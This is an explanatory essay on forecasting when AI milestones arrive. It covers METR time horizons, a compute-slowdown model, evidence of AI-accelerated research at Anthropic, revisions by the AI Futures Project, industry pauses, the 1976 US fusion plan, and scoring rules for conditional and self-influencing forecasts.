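To estimate how a compute slowdown would change an arrival date, a forecaster needs to relate compute to what AI systems can do. One common measure of ability is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Its 80% time horizon is shorter, because it can do only easier tasks that reliably. The tasks are mostly software work.

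The 50% time horizon of the best systems doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026 METR revised its estimates using more tasks, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) says the trend now looks "a little different". Some forecasters think the doubling time has fallen to about four months.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derived a simple relationship between this trend and compute. They begin with the idea that the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. If better algorithms let a developer get the same result from half the compute, that is as good as having twice as many chips. In terms of growth rates:

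growth of horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithms)

Here γ measures how strongly the time horizon responds to extra training compute.

Next, they assume that developers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute. Ideas may get harder to find as algorithms improve, so a fixed amount of experimental compute brings slower and slower progress. To keep algorithms improving at a steady rate, developers have to keep increasing the compute they spend on experiments. After an adjustment period, which the model puts at a matter of months:

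growth of algorithms = r × growth of experimental compute

where r measures the return on research. Finally, if training and experimental compute grow at the same rate:

growth of horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth of compute

In this model, time horizons grow in proportion to compute. If the growth of compute halves, the growth of time horizons halves too. (Growth rates here are logarithmic, so half of fourfold a year is twofold a year.)

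Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for r at OpenAI. If compute doubles twice a year, the time horizon doubles about 1.8 times a year (2 × 0.454 × (1 + 0.95)), or once every 6.8 months, which is close to METR's long-run trend. The match is only rough, because the estimate of r comes from separate research that also counted the work of staff.

Suppose the best AI system has a time horizon of 16 hours and a forecaster wants to know when it will reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work:

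doublings needed = log(167 ÷ 16) ÷ log(2) = 3.4

time needed at four months each = 13.5 months

time needed if compute growth halves = 27 months

Besides compute, researchers' time probably matters too. When Whitfill and colleagues account for OpenAI's staff, which has grown about 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute slows the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. In the example, the wait would then be about 25 months. If the company also hired more slowly, the original answer would hold.

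### How good the evidence for the model is

The model predicts that when a developer trains language models of several sizes with the same algorithms, the logarithm of time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families. Most of their 30 data points were time horizons they inferred from other benchmarks. A single slope for both families explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between models and benchmarks.

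The largest models did slightly worse than the line predicted. Meta had trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text, so the largest one may not have made the best use of its compute. Correcting for this raised the figure to 94.9%, but a curve that flattens slightly still fitted better. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive, because it covers only two model families.

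Comparing sizes within a family also tests only half of the model. It shows what extra training compute does when algorithms stay the same, but not whether experimental compute is what makes algorithms better. That second part accounts for nearly half of the growth in the calculation above. The historical record can't show whether it is right either. As with Wright's law, the possible causes grew steadily together, so staff and time could explain some of what the model attributes to compute.

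The argument also assumes that time horizons and compute have both grown at constant rates. But Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence that progress has sped up on three of the four measures it examined, mainly because of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. Switching to a new training method could let developers speed up progress without buying compute any faster than before, and the proportional relationship would then no longer hold.

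### Why a slowdown hurts distant milestones most

Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's spending projections, which The Information reported in September 2025. Under these projections, compute would grow at roughly its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. The model implies that AI systems would then reach a 50% success rate on one-month tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if the trend continued. They would reach an 80% success rate seven years later than on the trend.

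The higher standard is delayed longer because more of the progress towards it happens after the slowdown. Suppose the time horizon doubles every four months for two years and every eight months after that. A milestone five doublings away arrives in 20 months, before the slowdown. A milestone ten doublings away would take 40 months on the old trend. With the slowdown, developers complete six doublings in the first two years and need another 32 months for the remaining four, so the milestone arrives after 56 months, 16 months late. Delays grow further if returns to compute also diminish. In the version of the model with a flattening curve, one-week tasks arrive seven years late instead of two.

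This can give an AI forecast two peaks. *METR time horizons now 10x year* says some people inside AI companies used to think human-level AI might arrive while companies were still buying chips at an extraordinary rate, and could take much longer if it didn't. The post calls this view a bit overstated but agrees with the basic idea. If the median date falls between the two peaks, it is one of the less likely arrival dates.

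The seven-year delay depends on a plan that OpenAI made in 2025 and can change. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's compute spending was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Anthropic had spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Compute also gets cheaper every year, so there was no sign yet of a slowdown. These figures don't contradict the model, because it predicted no slowdown until about 2028.

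A larger investment plan would shorten the delay, though perhaps by less than its size suggests. Suppose a new plan gives OpenAI twice as much compute in 2030 as the old one, with the same growth afterwards. With the values of γ and r above, doubling the compute adds about 0.9 doublings of time horizon. If the time horizon takes eight months to double by then, later milestones arrive about seven months sooner. To remove the delay, OpenAI would have to keep its compute growing at the old rate.

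### AI that speeds up AI research

Developers also use their own AI systems to help with research. If a shortage of researchers is holding back progress, better AI can speed up the work on its successor, which can speed up research even more. In the extreme case, often called a software-only singularity, progress keeps accelerating without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues rule this out by assuming that compute alone limits how fast algorithms improve. They say their model is accurate only until such an acceleration begins, if it ever does.

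In November 2026, METR published evidence that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic, after its staff had spent eleven weeks there interviewing employees and examining internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times.

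The estimate comes mainly from Anthropic's version of a capability index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration at the time of its report, and called this judgement substantially uncertain.

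Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. But people tend to overestimate such gains, and the pace of progress had only doubled.

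Extra compute might explain a small acceleration, but hardly a doubling. METR was confident that Anthropic had not sped up the growth of its training compute, which leaves experimental compute in the model of Whitfill and colleagues. If the capability index responds to compute as time horizons do, doubling the rate of progress would require experimental compute to grow nearly seventyfold a year, up from fourfold. An acceleration of 1.3 times would require about ninefold growth. Anthropic's total spending on compute was growing fourfold a year, though it could have moved chips from other work to experiments.

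Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes a more moderate case for compute. He uses a formula in which both inputs matter:

pace of software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

To double the pace with labour alone, AI would have to make the company's researchers about 3.5 times as productive. If the company also doubled its research compute, AI would have to make them only twice as productive. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more compute for them, because they have more ideas to test. When he allows for this, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

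METR and Tadepalli partly answer different questions. If Anthropic bought extra chips only because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI indirectly caused the effect of those chips too. The split between compute and AI labour still matters for what happens next, because if much of the speed-up needs extra research compute, it will weaken when chips run short, and a government could restrain it by restricting compute. If AI labour can do most of the work by itself, a chip shortage or compute restrictions would slow it less. METR saw no significant bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration, but thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of those bottlenecks.

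### How the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has revised its forecasts several times since late 2025. It explains its reasons in enough detail for readers to separate new evidence from changes in assumptions and definitions. This section uses two of its milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI that a leading company would choose over its human engineers for software engineering if it could keep only one. The Superhuman AI Researcher comes later, when the company would do better with only automated researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI.

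| Date of revision | What changed | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding moved about 3 to 5 years later than in the previous model | New assumptions |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder moved about 1.5 years earlier | New evidence and new assumptions |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder moved slightly earlier | New methods |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher moved to 2027 | New evidence, mainly from METR |

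The December change came largely from a new forecasting model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes much of the difference to expecting AI to speed up research less before it can fully automate coding. The later date was therefore not a sign that AI progress had disappointed.

In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Some of their reasons were new evidence, such as results from three newly tested models. They also shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5, partly because METR's revised measure showed a faster trend.

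But Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need at 80% reliability, from three years to one, because one of the new models impressed him. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his doubling time. In a simple extrapolation, lowering the requirement accounts for roughly a third of his revision. Impressive performance may well justify the change, but a forecaster who already counts the model's high score risks counting the same success twice by also lowering the requirement.

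By August the group had found the required time horizon so hard to pin down that it added other methods. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer to extrapolate uplift, meaning how many times faster engineers work with AI. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was then 2, that the part above 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would need an uplift of 20:

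time needed = 5 × log(19 ÷ 1) ÷ log(2) = 21 months

This gives May 2028. The date depends heavily on present uplift, which nobody had measured well. A METR study had found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR believed this was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. An Anthropic staff survey had found an uplift of 4. Starting from 1.2 gives about 33 months, and starting from 4 gives about 13.

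The three forecasters combined all their methods with their own judgement and reached median dates of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 for an Automated Coder. Lifland, whose median was the latest, gave a 10% chance of arrival after October 2070. Small changes in their medians are therefore not very informative, given how uncertain each forecast is.

METR's report then led to a much larger revision. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took it to mean that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Less than three months earlier, the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All of them now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030.

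In August, Kokotajlo's headline date was November 2027, for an Automated Coder. The new headline date was also in 2027 but was for a harder milestone, so comparing the two dates understates the revision.

METR's evidence also goes against the December revision's assumption that AI would do relatively little to speed up research before it could automate coding. But the new forecast is only as reliable as the 1.7 figure for the speed-up from AI. The speed-up would be about 1.7 if scores had grown 1.9 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9. With METR's lower estimate of 1.4 for the growth in scores, it would be about 1.3. With Tadepalli's share of under half instead of 80%, it would be less than 1.45, even if METR's main estimate of 1.9 was right.

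The group's simpler extrapolations put the Superhuman AI Researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Its full model gave a median of February 2027 after the group discarded the simulations that didn't match a 1.7 speed-up. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and they warned that the modelling might contain errors.

The November forecast, like the August one, assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", and this assumption can change whether a milestone is more likely than not to arrive by a given date. If a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one, and thinks a slowdown is 30% likely, the unconditional chance is 48%.

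### Slower forecasts and sceptics

Surveys of experts have usually given much later dates. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the median date AI researchers gave for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2059. That is a far harder test than automating AI research, which explains part of the gap. The survey also came before most of the progress and investment that the newer forecasts take into account.

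Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, provides some evidence about which forecasters have been more accurate lately by comparing forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. He found that the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd also underestimated progress in his own forecasts.

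That record is a reason to move slow forecasts earlier, but it covers only one 18-month episode of progress. If faster investment caused everyone's error, a slowdown in investment could make the next forecasts too early. Todd was also scoring near-term progress, which doesn't show who is right about milestones decades away.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam doubts that benchmark progress carries over to ordinary work because, he argues, benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. He cites data from OpenAI and Google showing that AI systems manage much shorter tasks in the companies' actual research than METR's trend suggests. He says the time horizon at 80% success on OpenAI's internal work also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasters' extrapolations implied.

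Naam's evidence and METR's can both be right. METR found faster progress on well-specified tasks at Anthropic, while Naam looked at messier work, with little or no data from Anthropic. A forecaster has to decide which kind of work is the bottleneck. If AI systems speed up coding tenfold but people still have to choose the experiments and interpret the results, that human work will limit overall progress, as field trials did in the Amdahl's law example. This is why AI Futures makes "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments, central to its model.

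Even people who took METR's report seriously reacted differently. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50% and thought some people were overreacting. The companies' statements had already led him to expect fast progress, so he thought the report should have changed forecasts less. In late November, Inc. Russia reported that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had raised his estimate of the chance of human-level AI by 2028 from 50% to 65% amid a series of scientific results.

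### Pauses and calls to slow down

In 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* named the most credible reasons AI might depart from its trend. They included shortages of chips or energy, the automation of research, and changes in how society coordinates AI development, such as tight regulation or a loss of investor confidence. By the autumn of 2026, AI companies themselves were discussing a change of this last kind.

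A call to slow AI development is weak evidence that anyone has slowed down. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve AI models more slowly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's chief executive and President Trump opposed it. At the time, METR was inside Anthropic gathering the evidence that the company's progress had doubled in speed.

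OpenAI announced in August that it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and in September it announced a broader pause while it improved its safeguards. By late November it had released two new models, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. Nobody outside the company can tell when those models would have come out without the pauses.

Adding the full length of a pause to the forecast arrival date is right only if everything stops at every developer and then restarts exactly where it left off. Usually some work continues. Epoch AI's *Power Demands of Frontier AI Training* estimates that training, experiments and running models for users each take about a third of AI's electricity. A company that pauses training can use the chips for experiments, while builders carry on with the next data centre. If the next training run was waiting for that data centre anyway, the pause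 does not delay the run.

Developers can also make up some of the time lost to a delay. Suppose a company puts off a 12-week training run for six weeks, and its compute doubles every nine months. By then the company has about 11% more compute, so the run takes 10.8 weeks and finishes less than five weeks late.

If only one developer pauses, its rivals limit the delay. When a second company is three weeks behind the leader, a six-week pause by the leader delays the first arrival by at most three weeks. Other companies might pause too, or they might work faster because they see a chance to overtake the leader.

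A pause can also delay progress by more than its own length if it changes how people work afterwards. Suppose new safeguards permanently slow progress by 10%. Going from 16 hours to 167 would then take 15 months instead of 13.5, a delay of more than six weeks on top of the pause itself. Restrictions on how staff use the newest models could have a similar effect if those models were speeding up research.

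A sustained slowdown, like the one Amodei proposed, could matter much more than a pause. If developers halved their rate of progress, those 13.5 months would become 27. But they would have to agree on how to measure progress. thezvi reports that OpenAI has proposed using its models' perplexity (a measure of how well they predict text) after pre-training. If companies slowed progress only on that measure, they could keep improving their models through reinforcement learning, much as they did when human-written text became scarce.

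A pause is also evidence about the technology. Developers are more likely to stop when their systems are more capable or harder to control than they expected. If capability is the reason, a pause suggests that the milestone was closer than forecasters thought. Suppose forecasters expected it in 20 months, but learn from the reason for a six-week pause that it was only 15 months away. Even if the pause delays the milestone by the full six weeks, their forecast should move from 20 months to about 16.5.

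### Whether the forecasts changed what people did

Published timelines have influenced the debate over slowing AI development. Lifland and colleagues used their November forecast to call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. It is much harder to tell whether such forecasts have changed investment or policy. Companies were already spending heavily on chips and could see their own models improving before outsiders published timelines.

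There is clearer evidence that measurements of progress are linked to company policy. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which the company reaches when AI makes its progress twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much. In November 2026, Anthropic said it might be about to reach this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thought it already had. She works at METR but didn't take part in its investigation. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that models from July had crossed an earlier warning threshold.

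A fixed threshold makes the company's response change abruptly, and an abrupt change can leave a public forecast with no correct value. The threshold also makes the response depend heavily on an uncertain measurement. METR's 95% range for the acceleration in benchmark scores is 1.5 to 2.8, which includes the threshold of 2. The policy also requires AI to be a plausible cause of the acceleration.

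Anthropic worried about how its rivals would react to METR's findings. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had withheld the details of what was driving the speed-up, partly because they were commercially sensitive and partly because they might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. The semiconductor industry had published its bottlenecks so that suppliers would work on them, whereas Anthropic kept its findings private partly to avoid that effect. Outside forecasters therefore have to estimate the next date without those findings.

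## How to state, revise and score such forecasts

In July 1976 the US government published several dates for its first demonstration fusion plant, each for a different level of effort. The U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) called these levels "Logics":

| Level of effort | Demonstration plant | Total cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
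|---|---|---|
| Logic I: steady research | Might never be built | No total given |
| Logic II: moderate growth | About 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| Logic III: aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Logic IV: accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| Logic V: maximum effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

The planners explained that other people would decide how much the country needed fusion and how much to spend on it, so they prepared a plan for each possible decision. The Logic II plan cost more in total than the Logic IV plan because it was slower, so its running costs continued for longer.

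The dates also depended on the research results. The leading design at the time was the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped magnetic chamber. Under Logic III, a tokamak plant might open in 1995 if early results were good or in 2005 if they were disappointing. If the results were poor in both physics and engineering, the planners would reassess the programme, and they gave no date for that case.

Congress provided much less money than Logic III required. The table compares two of the Logics with the actual budgets from *OFES and DP Budgets for Fusion, 1953-2002*, converted to 1978 dollars:

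| Fiscal year | Logic II | Logic III | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | $303 million | $410 million | $332 million |
| 1981 | $386 million | $648 million | $305 million |
| 1990 | $613 million | $746 million | $173 million |
| 1998 | $683 million | $654 million | $105 million |

Between 1978 and 1998 the programme received about $4.6 billion, or 30% of the Logic III total. Dean (2004), in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*, recounts that Congress passed an act in 1980 calling for a 20-year, $20 billion effort, but the energy crisis was ending and nobody carried out its provisions. The Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor, already under way in 1976, was the last major machine the programme built on the path to a power plant.

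### What the missed dates prove

The 1998 date for opening a demonstration plant was a forecast conditional on Logic III funding. The programme never had that funding, so the fact that no plant opened that year doesn't refute the plan.

The low funding doesn't confirm the plan either. Someone who thought in 1976 that fusion couldn't work by 2000 at any price would also have expected no plant in 1998. The planners and this sceptic disagreed only about what would happen with more money, so we can't tell from what happened which was right.

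Dean thinks fusion researchers would probably have achieved ignition, a self-sustaining reaction, by 2004 if the government had built a test machine proposed around 1990. He chaired the task force that wrote the 1976 plan, so he has a personal reason to blame the budget. He may still be right, but nobody can check because the government didn't build the machine.

The plan's early steps are easier to judge. It scheduled the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor to start up in mid-1981, but the machine produced its first plasma in December 1982. A delay of about a year and a half on a funded project suggests that the schedule was somewhat optimistic, though funding was already below Logic III by then.

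The planners gave no probabilities for the five levels of funding, so a reader who wanted to know when fusion would arrive had to guess how likely Congress was to fund an aggressive programme for 20 years. In 1990 another government panel recommended 2025 as the target for a demonstration plant, assuming that the yearly budget would rise from $318 million to $620 million by 1996. According to Dean, Congress instead cut it to $244 million in 1996. The funding record since 1976 had given the panel good reason to doubt that the budget would rise.

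### Stating the forecast

A forecaster could improve on the 1976 plan by starting with a test for arrival and a list of conditions that covers every possibility without overlap. Each condition should be clear enough that a stranger could tell whether it occurred. "Aggressive funding" is too vague, but a forecaster could have defined three levels of total funding for 1978 to 1983, in 1978 dollars: at least $3 billion, between $2 billion and $3 billion, and under $2 billion. Logic III called for about $3.5 billion over those years and Logic II for about $2.1 billion. The actual total was about $1.9 billion, so by the end of 1983 it would have been clear that the lowest level applied.

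The forecaster then gives each condition a probability and forecasts the arrival date under each, which together also give the unconditional forecast.

The forecast should also name the observations that would show a bottleneck easing. The 1976 plan did this well. Its planners scheduled a 1979 review of tokamaks, at which they would rate the physics and the engineering as good, fair or poor, using definitions written in advance. They also listed 21 things a power plant would need, such as materials and a way of handling tritium fuel, and set four levels of test for each, from early experiments to a full-scale prototype. These tests are better evidence of progress than spending is.

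The forecaster should record every revision with its date, the old and new numbers, and whether the reason was new evidence, an intervention or a reaction to the forecast. If the forecaster changes the arrival test or finds an arithmetic mistake, they should restate the old forecast using the new test or the corrected arithmetic before revising it. Otherwise readers may mistake the change for news about the technology.

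### A worked revision record

Take the earlier technology with a 46% chance of arriving by 2035. The forecaster saw a 40% chance of a government programme, a 70% chance of arrival with it and a 30% chance without it. Now suppose the programme consists mainly of a test facility, which has a 25% chance of opening a year late:

| Case | Probability of the case | Chance of arrival by 2035 in that case | Contribution |
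|---|---|---|---|
| Programme, facility on time | 30% | 76% | 22.8 points |
| Programme, facility late | 10% | 52% | 5.2 points |
| No programme | 60% | 30% | 18.0 points |
| Total | 100% | | 46.0 points |

The record might then continue like this:

| Date | News | Reason for revising | Chance of arrival by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | First forecast | | 46% |
| June 2027 | Government launches the programme | Intervention | 70% |
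| March 2029 | Contract dispute delays the facility by a year | Intervention | 52% |
| May 2029 | Government cites the 52% forecast and hires a second builder | Reaction | 58% |

The launch raises the forecast by only 24 of the programme's 40 points, because the first forecast already included the other 16. (The 70% also allows for what the government's choice to launch reveals about the obstacle.)

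The delay then lowers the forecast by 18 points. The forecaster records it as an intervention because the contract dispute changed what the government delivered but provided no evidence about the technology. If the facility were late because its magnets kept failing, the failures would be new evidence about the technology, and the forecaster should also lower the forecasts for other countries that need the same magnets.

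In May the forecaster thinks the second builder has a 25% chance of recovering the lost year, so the forecast is (0.25 × 76%) + (0.75 × 52%), or 58%. The government's statement is some evidence that this was a reaction, but officials may cite a forecast to justify a decision they had already made.

### Scoring the intervention and the technology separately

A common way to score a probability forecast is the squared error, also called the Brier score. If p is the forecast probability, the score is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

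Recall the second forecaster who also reached 46%, by giving the programme a 60% chance and arrival a 50% chance with it and a 40% chance without it. Suppose the programme goes ahead and the technology arrives by 2035:

| Forecast | First forecaster | Error | Second forecaster | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The programme goes ahead | 40% | 0.36 | 60% | 0.16 |
| The technology arrives, given the programme | 70% | 0.09 | 50% | 0.25 |
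| The technology arrives | 46% | 0.29 | 46% | 0.29 |

The two forecasters score equally well on the last row, but the first scores better on the technology and the second on the government. One case proves little, but separate scores over many cases would show whose judgement to trust on each question.

The forecasts for a world without the programme, 30% and 40%, get no score, and neither does the 1998 date for fusion. The best indirect check on them is the forecaster's record on other conditional forecasts whose conditions did occur. That record can mislead, because governments don't choose at random which programmes to fund. A forecaster who does well on funded technologies may know much less about neglected ones.

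### How the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub judged its projections

Epidemiologists faced the same problem during the pandemic. *Informing pandemic response in the face of uncertainty*, by Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, explains that people can't forecast epidemics more than a few weeks ahead with much confidence, partly because nobody knows how human action will affect transmission. From December 2020 the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub therefore asked several modelling teams to project cases, hospital admissions and deaths under scenarios that specified, for example, how many people would get vaccinated or how easily a new variant would spread.

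*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* covers nearly 1.8 million national and state-level projections. It separately assesses how close each scenario's assumptions came to events and how well the models were calibrated, and reports that performance varied widely with both. The scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average, until unanticipated new variants made their assumptions wrong. While the assumptions held, a combination of all the models was consistently more reliable than any single one, and its ranges contained the true figures about as often as they should have.

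Technology forecasters can copy the method of checking the assumptions first and then scoring the forecast for the period in which they held. But the Hub had new results every week from every state, while a technology arrives only once, so forecasters would have to apply the method to yearly milestones or to many technologies. They should also decide in advance how closely a scenario must match events, since none matches exactly.

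### When a score rewards changing the outcome

Squared error is a proper scoring rule, meaning forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The usual proof assumes that the forecast can't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956 and that most later work relies on it.

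Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, examine what happens without it. Suppose that, after the launch in the example, each extra percentage point in the published forecast attracts enough investment to raise the true chance of arrival by a quarter of a point:

true chance = 52.5% + 0.25 × published chance

The honest forecast is 70%, because publishing 70% makes the true chance 70%. Its expected squared error is 0.21. Publishing 80% raises the true chance to only 72.5% but lowers the expected error to 0.205, the lowest possible. A forecaster who cares only about the score will therefore publish 80%, overstating the true chance by 7.5 points.

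Exaggerating improves the forecaster's score because it makes the outcome more certain, and therefore easier to predict, with only a small loss of accuracy. If each one-point change in the published forecast moved the true chance by 0.4 points instead, with the honest forecast still at 70%, the forecaster would score best by publishing 100%, even though the true chance would be 82%.

For a yes-or-no question scored by squared error, the researchers' limit on the exaggeration works out as:

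gap between published and true chance ≤ strength of reaction × distance of the published chance from 50%

In the first example this is 0.25 × 30, or 7.5 points, which matches the gap exactly. So the incentive is small if people barely react to a forecast. But Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper scoring rule removes it in every case. When they simulated 948 random reactions to forecasts with five possible outcomes, the forecasts with the best scores were often wrong by more than 5 to 10%. Those reactions came from a simple mathematical model, so the figures don't show how large the errors are in practice.

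Conditional forecasts solve part of the problem. If publishing a forecast can affect arrival only by making the programme more or less likely, the 70% and 30% stay correct whatever the forecaster publishes, and only the 40% changes. But the forecaster may still distort the forecast to bring about the condition that gives a better score. If arrival is 95% likely with a programme and 50% likely without one, honest forecasts have expected squared errors of about 0.05 and 0.25, so the forecaster would expect a better score if the programme went ahead.

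The incentive can be worse when someone uses the forecasts to choose between options. Suppose a government will fund whichever of two paths has the higher forecast, and will score the forecaster only on the funded path. The forecaster knows that path A has a 50% chance of success and path B has a 10% chance. An honest report gets path A funded, with an expected error of 0.25. If the forecaster instead claims that path A has a 5% chance, the government funds path B, the worse path, and the expected error falls to 0.09. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that proper scoring rules can reward misleading reports when a decision depends on those reports.

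### Remedies and their costs

For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a specially designed scoring rule can make the exaggeration as small as anyone likes, provided there is a limit to how strongly people react. But the rewards become extremely uneven. A forecaster might gain millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% and a few cents for accuracy near 50%.

They also prove that no scoring rule can do the same with three or more outcomes. A forecaster could therefore use this remedy for a yes-or-no question, such as whether the technology will arrive by 2035, but not for a forecast spread over many possible arrival years. And when several forecasts would come true if published, the rule still rewards the forecaster for picking the highest or the lowest.

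Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, proposes a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation in a model where users can also audit the forecasts. The rules work for yes-or-no questions and particular kinds of reaction to the forecast, so the designer needs some idea of how people will respond.

Prediction markets are more practical. If each trader is too small to move the price much, nobody gains by trying to change the outcome, and the price ends up close to a forecast that is correct once published. This requires many small traders, and a question about an obscure technology may attract only a few. If several forecasts would each come true once published, the market could also settle on any of them, depending on where trading starts.

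Another option is to ask forecasters what would happen if nobody saw their forecasts. The organiser seals a random subset of the forecasts and scores only those. Forecasters then can't improve their scores by influencing anyone, but policymakers can't use the sealed forecasts. The published forecasts also answer a slightly different question, since they leave out the effect of publishing them.

Othman and Sandholm, and later Oesterheld and Conitzer, found that when forecasts guide a decision, the scoring rule has to match the decision-maker's goals. In the two-path example, the government could pay the forecaster more when the funded path succeeds. Whoever designs the rule then has to know what the government wants, which is difficult when it has several aims. The government could instead choose at random some of the time, as with the randomised conditional markets, but it would sometimes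 have to fund the worse path.

For most public forecasts of technology, the forecaster's reputation matters more than any formal score. The same incentive applies, and none of these remedies would remove it, but readers can at least ask what the forecaster would gain if people believed the forecast.

### What a forecast proves if it helped cause its own success

Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, measures how strongly a correct prediction supports the theory behind it by dividing the chance of the outcome if the theory is true by its chance if the theory is false. The outcome supports the theory if this ratio is above 1, and is no evidence either way if it is exactly 1.

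In his example, three people are voting for candidate X or candidate Y. An analyst's theory is that one of them, A, will vote for X, so the analyst predicts that X will win. If the analyst keeps quiet, the voters toss coins. Announcing the prediction can change their votes in different ways:

| Situation | X wins if the theory is true | X wins if the theory is false | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst keeps quiet | 75% | 25% | 3 |
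| First effect of announcing | 100% | 50% | 2 |
| Second effect | 75% | 100% | 0.75 |
| Third effect | 100% | 25% | 4 |

With the first effect, the announcement persuades another voter to back X, so X's victory is weaker evidence about A. With the second, X's victory is evidence against the theory, even though the prediction came true. With the third, X's victory is stronger evidence than if the analyst had said nothing. If an announcement guarantees the outcome, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the outcome is not evidence for or against the theory.

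The first effect is probably the most common with technology forecasts. Suppose a forecast rests on the theory that an obstacle is mild. Without publicity, the technology would have an 80% chance of arriving by 2035 if the theory is right and a 20% chance if it is wrong. Now suppose publishing the forecast attracts enough money to raise those chances to 90% and 60%. The ratio between them falls from 4 to 1.5, so arrival by 2035 becomes weaker evidence for the theory, because the money would probably have produced the technology even if the theory was wrong. The long success of Moore's law is likewise weak evidence for Moore's original reasoning, since companies spent so much on keeping to the law.

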